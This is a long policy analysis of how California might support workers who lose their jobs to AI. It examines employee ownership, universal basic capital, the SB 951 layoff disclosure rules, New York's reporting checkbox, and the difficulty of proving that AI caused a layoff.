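A worker who loses her job might not benefit from her employer's later success. Many companies move former employees' accounts out of company stock and into cash or ordinary funds. If software then doubled the value of the business, the gain would go to the people who still worked there.

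Workers with short service can keep more of their ESOP accounts if they lose their jobs in a large layoff. ESOP shares may take up to six years to vest fully, so a colleague on the same pay with two years' service might own only 20% of her $12,480 account. But when a company lays off at least a fifth of the people in the plan, the tax authorities normally presume that it has partly ended the plan, which makes the affected workers' accounts fully vested. If the 100 layoffs came from a plan with 400 members, the colleague would keep all $12,480.

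In a worker cooperative, each member buys a share and has one vote in electing the board. The cooperative credits some of its profits to members' accounts, usually according to the hours they worked. A member who leaves gets back what she paid for her share and the balance of her account, often over several years. She usually gets no part of any rise in the value of the business.

An employee ownership trust holds a company's shares indefinitely for the benefit of whoever works there. Staff may receive part of the profits, but they have no individual accounts, so a laid-off worker has nothing to cash in. The British retailer John Lewis, which has this kind of structure, paid no staff bonus in March 2024, while it was also cutting jobs.

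### Do employee-owned companies lay off fewer people?

Employee-owners seem to be laid off less often than other workers, though it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from ownership. Corey Rosen of the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), a non-profit that supports employee ownership, analysed the 2014 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. In it, 1.3% of employee-owners said they had been laid off in the past year, compared with 9.5% of other workers.

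That gap probably overstates how much employee ownership reduces layoffs. The survey asks whether people own stock in their current employer, so someone who lost a job at an employee-owned company and found another elsewhere can count as a non-owner. Companies sold to their staff also tend to differ from others before the sale. A trust that borrows to buy a company needs steady profits to repay the loan, and a company with steady profits tends to lay off fewer people whoever owns it.

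*How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* (Kurtulus and Kruse, 2017) followed listed American companies from 1999 to 2011 and found that those with employee ownership cut fewer jobs when the economy weakened. This is better evidence than a single survey, but employee ownership may not be the cause, because managers who like to share stock may also dislike layoffs.

Evidence from Italian cooperatives suggests how ownership could protect jobs. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, found that cooperatives paid 14% less on average than conventional companies, and that their wages varied more while their employment varied less. Members apparently accept lower pay in bad years to keep people in work, much as Work Sharing spreads a cut in hours across a department.

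*Employee Ownership and Economic Well-Being* (Nancy Wiefek, NCEO, 2017) also found that among workers aged 28 to 34, the median household net worth of employee-owners was 92% higher than that of other workers. Here too, ownership may not be the cause, since companies that offer stock often offer better jobs in other ways, and people who save may be more likely to stay long enough to collect it. The figure also covers people in work, and doesn't show how much of that wealth they could use in the month after a layoff.

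Workers who own stock in their employer can lose their jobs and their stakes together, as happened at Enron. In 1994, most groups of workers at United Airlines accepted pay cuts in return for 55% of its parent company. The airline cut about 20,000 jobs after the attacks of September 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, by which time the shares were almost worthless.

Automation also differs from a recession in that a company may cut jobs when it is doing well. An ESOP might do little to prevent that. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the duty that people who manage an ESOP owe its members concerns financial benefits, not the other advantages employee ownership might bring. If replacing a fifth of the analysts raises the share price, they have little reason to object. Members of a cooperative can at least elect a board that prefers shortening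 everyone's working week to cutting jobs.

### What California and Colorado do to encourage it

California has an employee ownership law but has not funded it. Legislators unanimously passed the California Employee Ownership Act in 2022 to create a hub that would advise business owners and workers. Before passing it, they dropped grants of up to $50,000 for feasibility studies because of budget concerns, and they then set aside no money for the rest, according to NCEO's *California Employee Ownership Program Not Funded*. Supporters asked for $500,000 a year for three years in Action Network's *Request for $1.5 million to fund the Employee Ownership Hub*. The yearly $500,000 would cover maximum unemployment benefits for about 43 people.

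NCEO's *California Governor's Executive Order on AI Supports EO* notes that the state had still not set up the hub when Newsom signed the order. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 12100.33* (2026), requires the Office of the Small Business Advocate to create it only "upon appropriation by the Legislature". Paragraph 10 therefore gives that office a task similar to the one legislators gave it in 2022, again without funding.

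The office does pay for some practical help. *Employee Ownership Case Study* (Martinez, 2025) describes how the office funded the non-profit Project Equity to advise Watershed Nursery, a grower of native plants in Richmond whose founders were looking for successors. The advisers studied whether the business was suitable for employee ownership, spoke to all the employees and planned the legal changes. The nursery is now a cooperative whose workers elect its board. Many conversions begin this way, with an owner who wants to retire, so they are unlikely to reach the staff of Meta or Cisco.

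State legislators have been less willing to go further. A bill to favour contractors with ESOPs in bidding for state-funded work failed in February 2026 (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB713*, 2025).

Colorado offers tax breaks as well as advice. One is a credit for half the cost of converting a business to employee ownership. An act of the Colorado General Assembly (2023) raised the limit on the credit to $40,000 for a cooperative or employee ownership trust and $150,000 for a larger category of conversion. An owner who spent $60,000 on lawyers and accountants to form a cooperative could claim $30,000. A later act extended the credit, let owners who sell to their staff exclude some of the gain from their taxable income, and gave cooperatives a deduction of up to $1 million a year, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Tax Incentives for Employee-Owned Businesses*.

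Colorado also has an Employee Ownership Office, which must study whether employee-owned businesses grow more, last longer and have more engaged workers (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). For California's safety-net review, it would be more useful to know what these companies pay the workers they lay off and how soon they pay it.

Federal pension law governs ESOPs, so California could not simply order them to pay laid-off workers faster. It has more freedom with cooperatives, which organise under state law. It could require a cooperative to repay a laid-off member within, say, 90 days. That would be hard on a small nursery that had just lost its biggest customer.

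### Universal basic capital

Universal basic capital would give a stake to every resident, including people who have never worked for a company with shares. Le Grand, in *A Springboard for New Citizens*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century revolutionary writer Thomas Paine, who wanted to give everyone £15 at 21, funded by an inheritance tax. In 1999 the American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving $80,000 at 21 to people who had finished high school and had no criminal record.

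The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the writer Nathan Gardels have done most to promote the current version of this idea, universal basic capital. In the Berggruen Institute's *Sharing the Wealth as We Recover Health*, Berggruen used the term for a fund that pools shares in companies and "distributes dividends to all citizens". Berggruen and Gardels's *Universal Basic Capital* also describes individual investment accounts. They argue that AI will increase the share of income that goes to people who own assets rather than to workers, so governments should spread ownership of assets in advance.

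They distinguish this sharply from a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which they call a "redistributive handout". Le Grand thinks the two are forms of the same policy, because a person can invest capital to produce an income, or borrow capital and repay the loan from a guaranteed income. At 4% a year, $25,000 of capital is worth about the same as $1,000 of annual income.

Le Grand is right only if people can sell their stake or borrow against it. A laid-off analyst who could withdraw her $25,000 stake would have more than twelve weeks of her old pay. If the government instead kept the $25,000 in a fund and sent her the proceeds, she would receive $1,000 a year, which is in effect a small basic income. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* identifies this question of control as the main difference between proposals for sharing wealth from advanced AI.

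Letting people sell their shares and barring them from selling both have critics. *Giving Workers a Stake in A.I. Gains Traction* (Sorkin, 2026) reported the worry that rich investors would buy out people who needed money quickly. It also quoted Betsey Stevenson, a former chief economist at the US Labor Department, who objected that OpenAI shares she could never sell would help make the company "last forever". A fund that owned a small part of every company would largely meet her objection, because it would not favour one AI company over its rivals.

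OpenAI itself proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for the federal government to take half of every AI company with annual sales above $200 million. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) reported his estimate that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay each American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. That dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. But many of the most valuable AI companies were not yet profitable, and if they paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments.

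### What Newsom has said about it

Newsom has been interested in the idea for years. In 2019 he called for a "data dividend" from technology companies and asked the Berggruen Institute to work out how it might operate. On 19 May 2026, two days before he signed the order, he told a conference in Washington: "We don't need charity. We need ownership. It's universal basic capital".

Governor Newsom's press office used the phrase "universal basic capital" when it announced the order, but the phrase does not appear in the order or in the press release's list of agency assignments. The closest wording in the order is "universal access to capital", which the preamble uses for a children's savings scheme. Reporters understandably followed the announcement. Sorkin wrote that the order tells officials to study universal basic capital, and The Decoder's *California governor signs first US executive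 order to protect workers* listed a review of it among the specifics. The order does not assign that study to any agency, although the Labor Agency could mention the idea in its recommendations.

A month later, Newsom made a more explicit proposal, but for federal policy. In *It's time for a national billionaires’ tax and a new social compact*, he called for a national public equity fund that would take "a major stake in the new economy", and wrote that part of it could pay for "significant severance and portable benefits". Some of the money from a stake held for every resident would then go to people who had lost work, and the public would pay for it rather than the employer. He didn't give the fund's size or a formula for the severance. According to KEYT, an aide said the fund would also cover childcare, higher education and career training, so payments to displaced workers would compete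 with several expensive programmes for the same money.

### CalKIDS and Alaska's dividend

CalKIDS, the children's scheme mentioned in the order's preamble, puts money into savings accounts for education after high school. Most newborns now get $100, and the state adds up to $75 more if their parents register and link an account of their own. Low-income pupils in public schools get $500, plus another $500 if they are in foster care and another $500 if they are homeless. The preamble's "up to $1,500 invested for all Californian children" is literally true, but very few children qualify for that much.

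At a 5% return, $500 would grow to about $898 over twelve years, which might pay for textbooks. The analyst cannot use her daughter's account to pay rent or retrain.

Britain tried something similar with its Child Trust Fund, which gave most children £250 at birth and again at seven. The government began closing it in 2010 to save money, and few people objected. Le Grand thinks this was because the sums were small and the children who would lose them were too young to complain or not yet born. He prefers a large grant at 18, which voters would notice losing.

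Alaska began saving part of its oil income in the Permanent Fund in the 1970s and has paid residents, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022. In 2025 it was $1,000, or half a week's pay for the analyst.

Alaska's yearly cash dividend to residents does not seem to stop people working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states and found no fall in overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

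Alaska's experience is less reassuring, because residents can't sell a share of the state's fund or demand a fixed payment from it. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $108,000 for each resident, and 4% of that would be more than $4,300 each. But legislators spent most of what they withdrew on public services instead of dividends. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker used a veto to cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld his decision.

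### A $1,000 dividend for every Californian

California has about 39.5 million residents, so paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost $39.5 billion annually. If the state covered this by withdrawing 4% of a fund each year, the fund would need to hold $987.5 billion, or $25,000 per resident. CalPERS, the state's pension fund for public employees, had $588 billion in October 2025.

| Yearly payment per resident | Capital needed per resident | Total fund |
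|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,500 | $98.75 billion |
| $1,000 | $25,000 | $987.5 billion |
| $12,000 | $300,000 | $11.85 trillion |
| $23,400 (the $450 weekly benefit, all year) | $585,000 | $23.1 trillion |

A tax would fill the fund slowly. Consultants working for the Berggruen Institute modelled a 1% tax on what large companies earn in California from targeted advertising, online platforms and sales of personal data. Using 2021 figures, they estimated that it would raise $434 million a year, or $11 per resident. If the state invested all of that, earned 5% a year after inflation and paid nothing out, the fund would take about 97 years to reach $987.5 billion. With ten times the revenue, it would take 52 years.

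Berggruen and Gardels suggest that generative AI would make the revenue much higher now, but they warn that companies might leave if California alone taxed them. Newsom makes the same argument against a state tax on billionaires. Taking shares would be quicker, and the Berggruen Institute has suggested offering tax benefits to technology companies that contribute them. But the state would need 5% of companies together worth $19.75 trillion, and it would give up tax revenue in exchange.

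### Everyone, or only people who lost work?

A universal dividend is a badly targeted way to help displaced workers. Between 2023 and 2025, 7.4 million Americans were displaced. If California had 11.5% of them, roughly its share of the country's workers, that would be about 284,000 people a year. Giving every Californian $1,000 would cost $39.5 billion, and the same money could give each of those displaced workers about $139,000.

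Supporters can reply that nobody would have to prove anything to receive the dividend. The freelance translator who cannot claim unemployment benefits would get it, and so would a graduate whom no company had hired. No employer could avoid paying by saying that it had cut jobs for some other reason. The money would continue after severance and benefits ran out, and if AI did shift income from wages to profits, a broad fund would grow with those profits. The analyst's dividend, unlike shares in an ESOP, would not depend on the fortunes of the company that dismissed her.

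These are good reasons to start building a fund, but not to rely on it to support people who lose their jobs in the next few years. Half of Americans have less than $500 in savings, according to a Nasdaq survey that Berggruen and Gardels cite, and $1,000 a year would not cover such a household's living expenses for six months without a salary.

Newsom's suggestion to use part of a fund for severance is more practical. Paying each of the 284,000 displaced Californians $16,000, the analyst's entitlement under New Jersey's formula, would cost about $4.5 billion a year. If the fund paid out 4% a year, it would need to hold about $114 billion. Even with ten times the revenue from the data tax, the state would need 17 years to save that much.

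## How could anyone show that a job was lost to AI?

If a severance fund paid only people displaced by AI, somebody would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss, and the support analyst's $16,000 could depend on that decision.

A round of layoffs is often only partly due to AI. Suppose her employer has 500 support analysts who each handle 500 customer requests a month, or 250,000 in total. The company loses some customers, and requests fall to 230,000, enough work for 460 people. It also buys software that answers 30,000 requests a month. That leaves 200,000, enough for 400 people, so the company lays off 100. Of those layoffs, 40 are due to lost customers and 60 to the software, but nobody can say which group the analyst belongs to. Few real employers could produce figures precise enough to calculate even that split.

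### How AI can cost someone a job

When people say a job was lost to AI, most mean that software took over the worker's tasks. Block's layoffs in February 2026 are the best-known example. Jack Dorsey credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams" in a statement quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), but a company can remove layers of management without AI.

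Other companies cut jobs to pay for AI. Meta did this in May, and according to the committee's analysis, Oracle laid off about 30,000 people in March to fund its AI infrastructure. The remaining employees may still have to do the work of those who were laid off. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in a statement that the money for these roles was going to AI even where AI was not taking over the work (CBS News, 2026).

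A company may also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work soon. If the software can't do the work and the company hires again a year later, AI never replaced the workers, but they still lost their jobs because the company expected it to.

Some workers lose their jobs because customers switch to AI. Chegg, a homework-help company in Santa Clara, cut 22% of its staff in May 2025 after students turned to chatbots. Chegg could have made those cuts without replacing any of the employees with AI.

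Jobs that companies never advertise are the hardest losses to trace. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 951* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI had dropped by 13%. A graduate who would have got one of those jobs cannot know which one, and has no employer to claim severance from.

A rule covering "jobs replaced by AI" would leave out most of these people, while one covering "layoffs connected with AI" would include nearly all of them, but not the graduate. The broader rule might also include a cook laid off from Oracle's canteen because there were fewer employees to feed.

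### The test in SB 951

California now has a legal test for whether AI caused job losses, but no payments depend on the result. Senate Bill 951, the September amendment to Cal-WARN, applies to employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff, closure or relocation. They must disclose more if AI or other automation "replacing or automating employment positions" caused the event "in whole or in substantial part", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

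Such an employer must put the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must give the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs that are substantially due to the technology, the tasks that the technology will take over, and the type of system involved. The analyst's employer might report 60 layoffs among support analysts in Sacramento, with a chatbot taking over password resets and billing questions. It would not have to name the chatbot or its supplier, although earlier drafts required this. EDD must publish summaries of the notices and a statewide summary every quarter.

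The law does not define "substantial part". In injury cases, California judges tell juries that a substantial factor must be more than a remote or trivial one, and a court might borrow that standard. Software that accounted for 60 of 100 layoffs would then easily qualify, but software that accounted for five might not. Layoffs like Oracle's would probably fall outside the law, because the company needed the money and AI was not replacing the positions. Chegg's probably would too. Layoffs made because an employer expects AI to take over the work could be covered, since employers must list tasks that "will be automated".

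Until July, the bill applied only to layoffs "caused in whole" by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, objected that this was "nearly impossible to establish", because companies weigh budgets, demand and reorganisation together. The committee's staff agreed that probably no layoff is ever due to AI alone. The bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, accepted looser wording, which made the bill cover more layoffs.

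In other ways, legislators narrowed the bill. Early versions required 90 days' notice of smaller layoffs, and the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show this falling to 60. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, wrote that the version dated 14 May still required 90 days, but the Senate's analysis of that version gives 60.

| | Early version | 14 May version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
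| Notice | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Size of layoff | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | 25 workers in 30 days | 50 employees in 30 days |
| Independent contractors | Covered after six months | Covered after six months | Not covered |
| First bid on the employer's other jobs | Yes, at employers with over 100 workers | Yes, at employers with over 100 workers, unless a union contract conflicts | No |
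| Permanent end to hiring for an occupation because of AI | Employer must notify the state | Employer must notify the state | EDD must report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028 |

The enacted law should take effect on 1 January 2027, because it sets no start date and, according to GovBuddy, most California bills begin on the first day of the year after the governor signs them. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, gives July 2027. That may be a mix-up with Senate Bill 947, on automated decisions about workers. The law firm Wiley gives 1 July 2027 for that bill in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. EDD warned that the computer changes for the May version could make a January start "operationally infeasible", so its first summaries may come late.

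SB 951 leaves Cal-WARN's thresholds unchanged, Littler notes, so an employer that lays off 45 people because of AI still doesn't have to file a notice. The bill also creates no separate penalty for leaving out the AI details. The existing fine of up to $500 a day is for failing to give notice, and lawyers could argue over whether an incomplete notice counts as notice. The state's Labor Commissioner can examine an employer's books, but has to suspect something first.

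Legislators removed a provision of the May version that would have helped show that a job was lost to AI. It would have let anyone report an employer to the Labor Commissioner and offer the employer's public statements, securities filings or shareholder reports as evidence. A company that had told investors AI made 500 workers unnecessary would have had trouble denying it to the state.

### No notices in New York and 142,393 job cuts nationwide

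Since March 2025, New York has required employers filing a layoff notice to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, to name the technology. New York's rules also cover smaller layoffs than California's do. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explains that a layoff of 25 full-time workers requires notice if they make up at least a third of the site's staff.

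More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, according to the National Law Review. None said that AI had contributed.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts that American employers announce, attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Giella reports that these made up 21% of all announced cuts, and that the number attributed to AI in the same period of 2025 was 54,694.

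The two counts cover different places and partly different periods, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most of New York's first year fell in 2025, when AI accounted for 4.5% of announced job cuts nationally, according to Fortune's *AI washing and forever layoffs* (2026). If 4.5% of the 160 companies had cut jobs because of AI, about seven should have ticked the box, and the chance that none did would be about one in 1,600. The calculation is rough because 4.5% is a share of jobs, not companies, and a few very large employers may account for most of the jobs cut because of AI.

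The counts also measure different things. A New York notice covers specific layoffs that are about to happen, while Challenger counts announcements. CME Group (2026) warns that these figures do not separate cuts planned for the near future from those years away, or layoffs from jobs that disappear when people leave voluntarily. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). An employer would not file a layoff notice in 2026 for a job it meant to cut in 2029.

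Challenger's AI category also seems to include cuts made to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, explaining the March figures in Search Engine Journal (2026), said AI was replacing coding work at technology companies, while other industries were still testing it. He said, "While it can't replace jobs completely, it is costing jobs."

New York's wording was not especially narrow, though, since technology only had to contribute to the layoffs. I think the audience matters more than the wording. Investors may welcome news that a company is automating, as they did when Block announced its cuts. In a survey by the job-search site Resume.org, cited in the Assembly committee's analysis, 59% of hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". A company gains nothing by ticking a box on a government form, and doing so could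 attract reporters, union organisers and legislators. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

New York's zero is therefore almost certainly too low, and Challenger's figure could be too high as a count of people AI has replaced. Challenger's figure is more useful as a record of how often employers cite AI as a reason for job cuts, which can rise because AI does more work or because the explanation has become fashionable.

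SB 951 should produce better information than New York's box, because employers have to name the tasks the technology will take over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported similar advice from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast, which both want employers' plans to identify the work AI changes. Officials can check a named task later. If the analyst's employer reports that a chatbot has taken over billing questions, then advertises six months later for people to answer them, an official can ask why.

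Other governments are trying to collect this information. Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices since October 2026. A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. New York legislators have passed a broader reporting requirement for private employers. In August, the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) urged Governor Hochul to sign it.

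### What unemployment claims can show

California's tracker does not collect employers' reasons for job losses, which avoids the problem of their motives. EDD and the California Policy Lab, a research group at the University of California, launched the tracker on 25 June 2026 and update it monthly.

The California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) describes two measures of an occupation's exposure to AI. One is whether AI could do the occupation's tasks or greatly reduce the time they take. The other is how often people use AI for those tasks. An occupation can score high on the first and low on the second if the software is good but few employers have adopted it. The researchers apply both measures to the former occupations of people who claim unemployment insurance. They then track claims from highly exposed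 occupations and compare their number with the level before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

At launch, the data ran to May 2026 and showed no statewide surge in claims, but claims had risen in some groups. Among people with a master's degree or doctorate in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 to between 16,000 and 22,000 from mid-2023 onwards, an increase of 23% to 69%. Claims from exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area also rose sharply and stayed high. Claims in the information sector, which includes software publishers and media companies, had returned to their earlier level by late 2025. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) also reported no large disproportionate increases by race, ethnicity, gender or age.

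The rise in graduates' claims is consistent with AI displacing them. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations did not rise as much, which makes a general slump among educated workers a less convincing explanation. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back by late 2022. Meta announced its 2022 layoffs three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Many of the programmers and analysts it laid off would have been in highly exposed occupations, but ChatGPT could not have caused their layoffs.

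An exposure score describes an occupation, so it cannot show whether a particular worker lost a job to AI. A programmer whose employer goes bankrupt after a fraud has the same score as a programmer whose employer bought a coding agent. The tracker also misses people who don't claim benefits, including freelancers, who cannot claim them, and graduates who have never had a job. If AI mainly stops companies from hiring, the number of claims might hardly change. The researchers describe the tracker as an early warning system and say it cannot determine whether AI caused particular layoffs.

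Legislators could still presume that AI displaced anyone laid off from an occupation highly exposed to it. California already presumes that certain cancers in firefighters came from their work unless the employer proves otherwise, because a firefighter could rarely prove which fire made him ill. A similar law for AI would spare workers from having to obtain their employers' software records. But thousands of people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI would also qualify, and workers in every occupation just below the cutoff would have a reason to lobby for a higher exposure score.

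### Who gains from the label

Employers would answer differently if money depended on their answers. If California required New Jersey's severance only for AI layoffs, reporting AI as the cause would cost the analyst's employer $1.6 million for 100 workers with her pay and length of service. Its lawyers would probably describe the layoffs as a reorganisation. The company might also lay people off first and switch the software on three months later, or introduce it gradually and keep each round of layoffs small.

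The incentive reverses if the public pays. A New Jersey bill would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. In California, the same extension would be worth up to $11,700 to each worker. If the state did not charge those benefits to the employer, the company could help its departing staff at no cost to itself by agreeing that AI was responsible. The 40 people whose jobs went because customers left would also benefit from agreeing, so nobody involved in the layoff would have a reason to object.

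This is also an argument against attaching severance to the notices under SB 951. Employers already have some reason to leave AI out of the notices. If citing AI also meant owing $1.6 million in severance, the notices would be much less reliable as statistics, and the state needs those statistics to judge whether AI layoffs are rising.

Even an honest official would make mistakes. Suppose employers lay off 1,000 people, and AI caused 200 of the layoffs, close to the share in Challenger's count. A strict test would require documents showing that software took over a particular person's work, while a loose one would accept almost any layoff at a company that had recently bought AI. The figures below are invented, but any real test would involve the same trade-off.

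| Test | Displaced by AI and paid | Displaced by AI and refused | Displaced by something else and paid | Cost at $16,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 140 | 16 | $1.2 million |
| Moderate | 120 | 80 | 80 | $3.2 million |
| Loose | 180 | 20 | 240 | $6.7 million |
| No test | 200 | 0 | 800 | $16 million |

Under the moderate test, the programme pays exactly 200 people, the same number as should qualify, so the total in an annual report would look right. But 80 of those paid should not have qualified, and the programme refuses another 80 who should have. The strict test saves money mainly by excluding most of the people the programme is for. Under the loose test, more than half of those paid lost their jobs for some other reason.

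Workers with less access to evidence would be refused more often. Someone whose former manager will sign a statement, or whose union has a lawyer, can produce the evidence, but a customer-service worker at a contractor may not know that the client replaced her team with a chatbot.

### How the trade programme certified cause

The United States has long experience of deciding why people lost their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the source of the wage insurance for older workers, also paid for retraining and extended income support, but only for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade.

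Congress began with a strict test in 1962. Workers had to show that tariff cuts were the major cause of a rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their job losses. The Tariff Commission, the federal agency that examined the claims, approved no group of workers until 1969. In 1974 Congress dropped the link to tariff cuts and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, meaning that they were an important cause but not necessarily the biggest. By 1980 annual spending had reached about $1.6 billion, much of it for car workers laid off during a recession. Many recipients had gone back to work before their money arrived. Congress cut the benefits in 1981.

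SB 951 has similarly moved from "caused in whole" to "in substantial part", though so far only for disclosure. Judging by the trade programme, such a change could turn a benefit that almost nobody gets into one that costs far more than legislators expected.

The programme sensibly decided claims for whole groups of workers. Three workers, their union, their employer or a state agency could file a petition. Federal investigators then collected sales and production figures from the company and could ask its customers whether they had switched to imports. An approved petition covered everyone laid off from that part of the business, usually from a year before the petition until two years after the decision. Under the same approach, the analyst would qualify with all her colleagues if software was an important cause of the 100 layoffs, and an investigator would not have to decide whether she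 was one of the 40 or one of the 60.

Congress eventually gave the Department of Labor 40 days to decide a petition. If California officials met a similar deadline, workers who filed as soon as they received 60 days' notice could have an answer before their last day.

But investigators disagreed about similar evidence. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) found that some were consistently more lenient, so approval depended partly on which investigator received the petition. He compared workers whose cases had gone to lenient and strict investigators, and estimated that the programme raised participants' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years.

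For years the department refused petitions from programmers whose employers had moved their work abroad, on the grounds that code sent electronically was not an "article" like a car or a shirt. It changed its position in 2006, after programmers sued. An AI programme would face many similar disputes, such as whether a spreadsheet macro or a self-checkout machine counts as AI. SB 951 defines AI broadly, and the disclosure rule also covers "other automated technology", which avoids some of these disputes by including nearly all automation.

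Proving that AI caused a layoff would often be harder than proving that imports did. Customs agencies record imports, and a customer can confirm that it now buys from Vietnam. The best evidence about the analyst's job would be her employer's records of how many requests the software answered, and a company facing a severance bill might not keep them for long. Investigators would need the power to demand those records and enough technical knowledge to tell whether a chatbot had resolved a complaint or just marked it closed.

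### Paying every displaced worker

The simplest alternative is to pay displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. New Jersey's severance law and ordinary unemployment insurance both do this. Payroll records are usually enough for an official to confirm that the layoff happened, how long the person had worked there and what she earned.

Paying $16,000 to every displaced Californian, whatever the cause of the layoff, would cost $4.5 billion a year. If AI caused 21% of layoffs, a perfect test for identifying them would reduce that to about $950 million.

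Both figures assume that everyone has the analyst's salary and eight years' service. A worker with four years' service who earned $1,300 a week would get $5,200 under New Jersey's formula. If that were the average, paying everyone would cost about $1.5 billion a year, and paying only those displaced by AI would cost about $310 million. The saving of nearly $1.2 billion is still large, but part of it would go on investigators and appeals, and in practice officials would refuse some of the people AI had displaced.

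Supporters of a special programme can argue that AI may destroy demand for a whole occupation. A hotel receptionist laid off in a bad winter can look for the same job in spring, while a translator may have to learn a new trade. That is a good reason to give the translator more help, but it also applies to a coal miner whose pit closed for reasons unrelated to AI. Few employers still want the skills of either the translator or the miner, and the state can estimate this from vacancies and wages without establishing why each job disappeared.

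I would therefore pay basic severance or benefits after any qualifying layoff, and reserve retraining and wage insurance for people whose occupations are shrinking. The tracker could help identify those occupations if officials combined it with data on hiring. They would misjudge some occupations, but a translator who was denied retraining as a result would still have received severance.

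## What has come of the order, and who can turn its ideas into law?

The Labor Agency's safety-net review was due on 17 November 2026. Web and news searches in early December turned up no public copy and no report that the agency had delivered it. The agency may have delivered it privately and on time, and the searches could have missed a document posted quietly on a state website. In the order, Newsom told the agency to "submit to the Governor" its review, but he did not tell anyone to publish it. He asked for "widespread publicity" only for the order itself.

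Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agency recommended a severance minimum, a role for company stock, more subsidised jobs or nothing at all. A reporter or a union could request the review under California's Public Records Act, which normally gives an agency ten days to say whether it will release a document. The state might refuse, because California courts have let governors withhold some records that would reveal how they reach decisions, and unpublished advice to a governor may qualify.

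Newsom publicised a different set of recommendations on 18 November, the day after the deadline, which came from an AI safety order he signed in September. According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), they would require independent oversight of AI developers and let the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. They do not cover pay for displaced workers.

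### The August and October assignments

The Governor of California (2026) announced the California Employment Development Department's dashboard on AI and jobs 55 days before its deadline. The department's *AI and the Labor Market* schedules the November figures for 17 December and the December figures for 14 January 2027, after Newsom has left office.

The governor was also the only required recipient of the review of academic research, due on 19 August. A search found no public copy of the work due on 15 October, which covers union bargaining, training programmes and ways to steer AI towards the public good. Newsom named no recipient for the bargaining and training reviews, so the agency could arguably complete them without sending anyone a report. Businesses' accounts of how technology affects their hiring should be easier to find, because EDD has to include them in its *California Labor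 Market Review*.

The order also relies on Engaged California, a state platform where residents discuss policy. Newsom opened a round of discussion there on AI and jobs in May, and paragraph 14 directs departments to use its findings in all their work under the order "to the extent practicable". The paragraph sets no date for the findings and does not require departments to explain how they used them. Even if thousands of Californians asked for compulsory severance, the Labor Agency could leave it out of its recommendations without giving a reason.

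### Unions, employers' lawyers and scholars on the order

Unions welcomed the order without much enthusiasm. Lorena Gonzalez of the California Labor Federation complained in May that studying the problem was not enough. Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, which represents state employees, was glad that Newsom was "finally acknowledging" what AI could do to workers and public services. She said state workers were already struggling with AI tools that made mistakes and created extra work. She wanted workers to have "a real seat at the table" when the state introduces such tools. The order only required agencies to review severance, though her union told readers that they had to prepare support "like improved severance packages".

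Law firms that advise employers mostly treated the order as a warning. In *California governor executive order mandates review of labor policies*, A&O Shearman expected closer scrutiny of workplace changes that involve AI. Ogletree Deakins thought the comparison with other countries might lead to proposals for mandatory severance. That is plausible, since Britain and Spain both require it.

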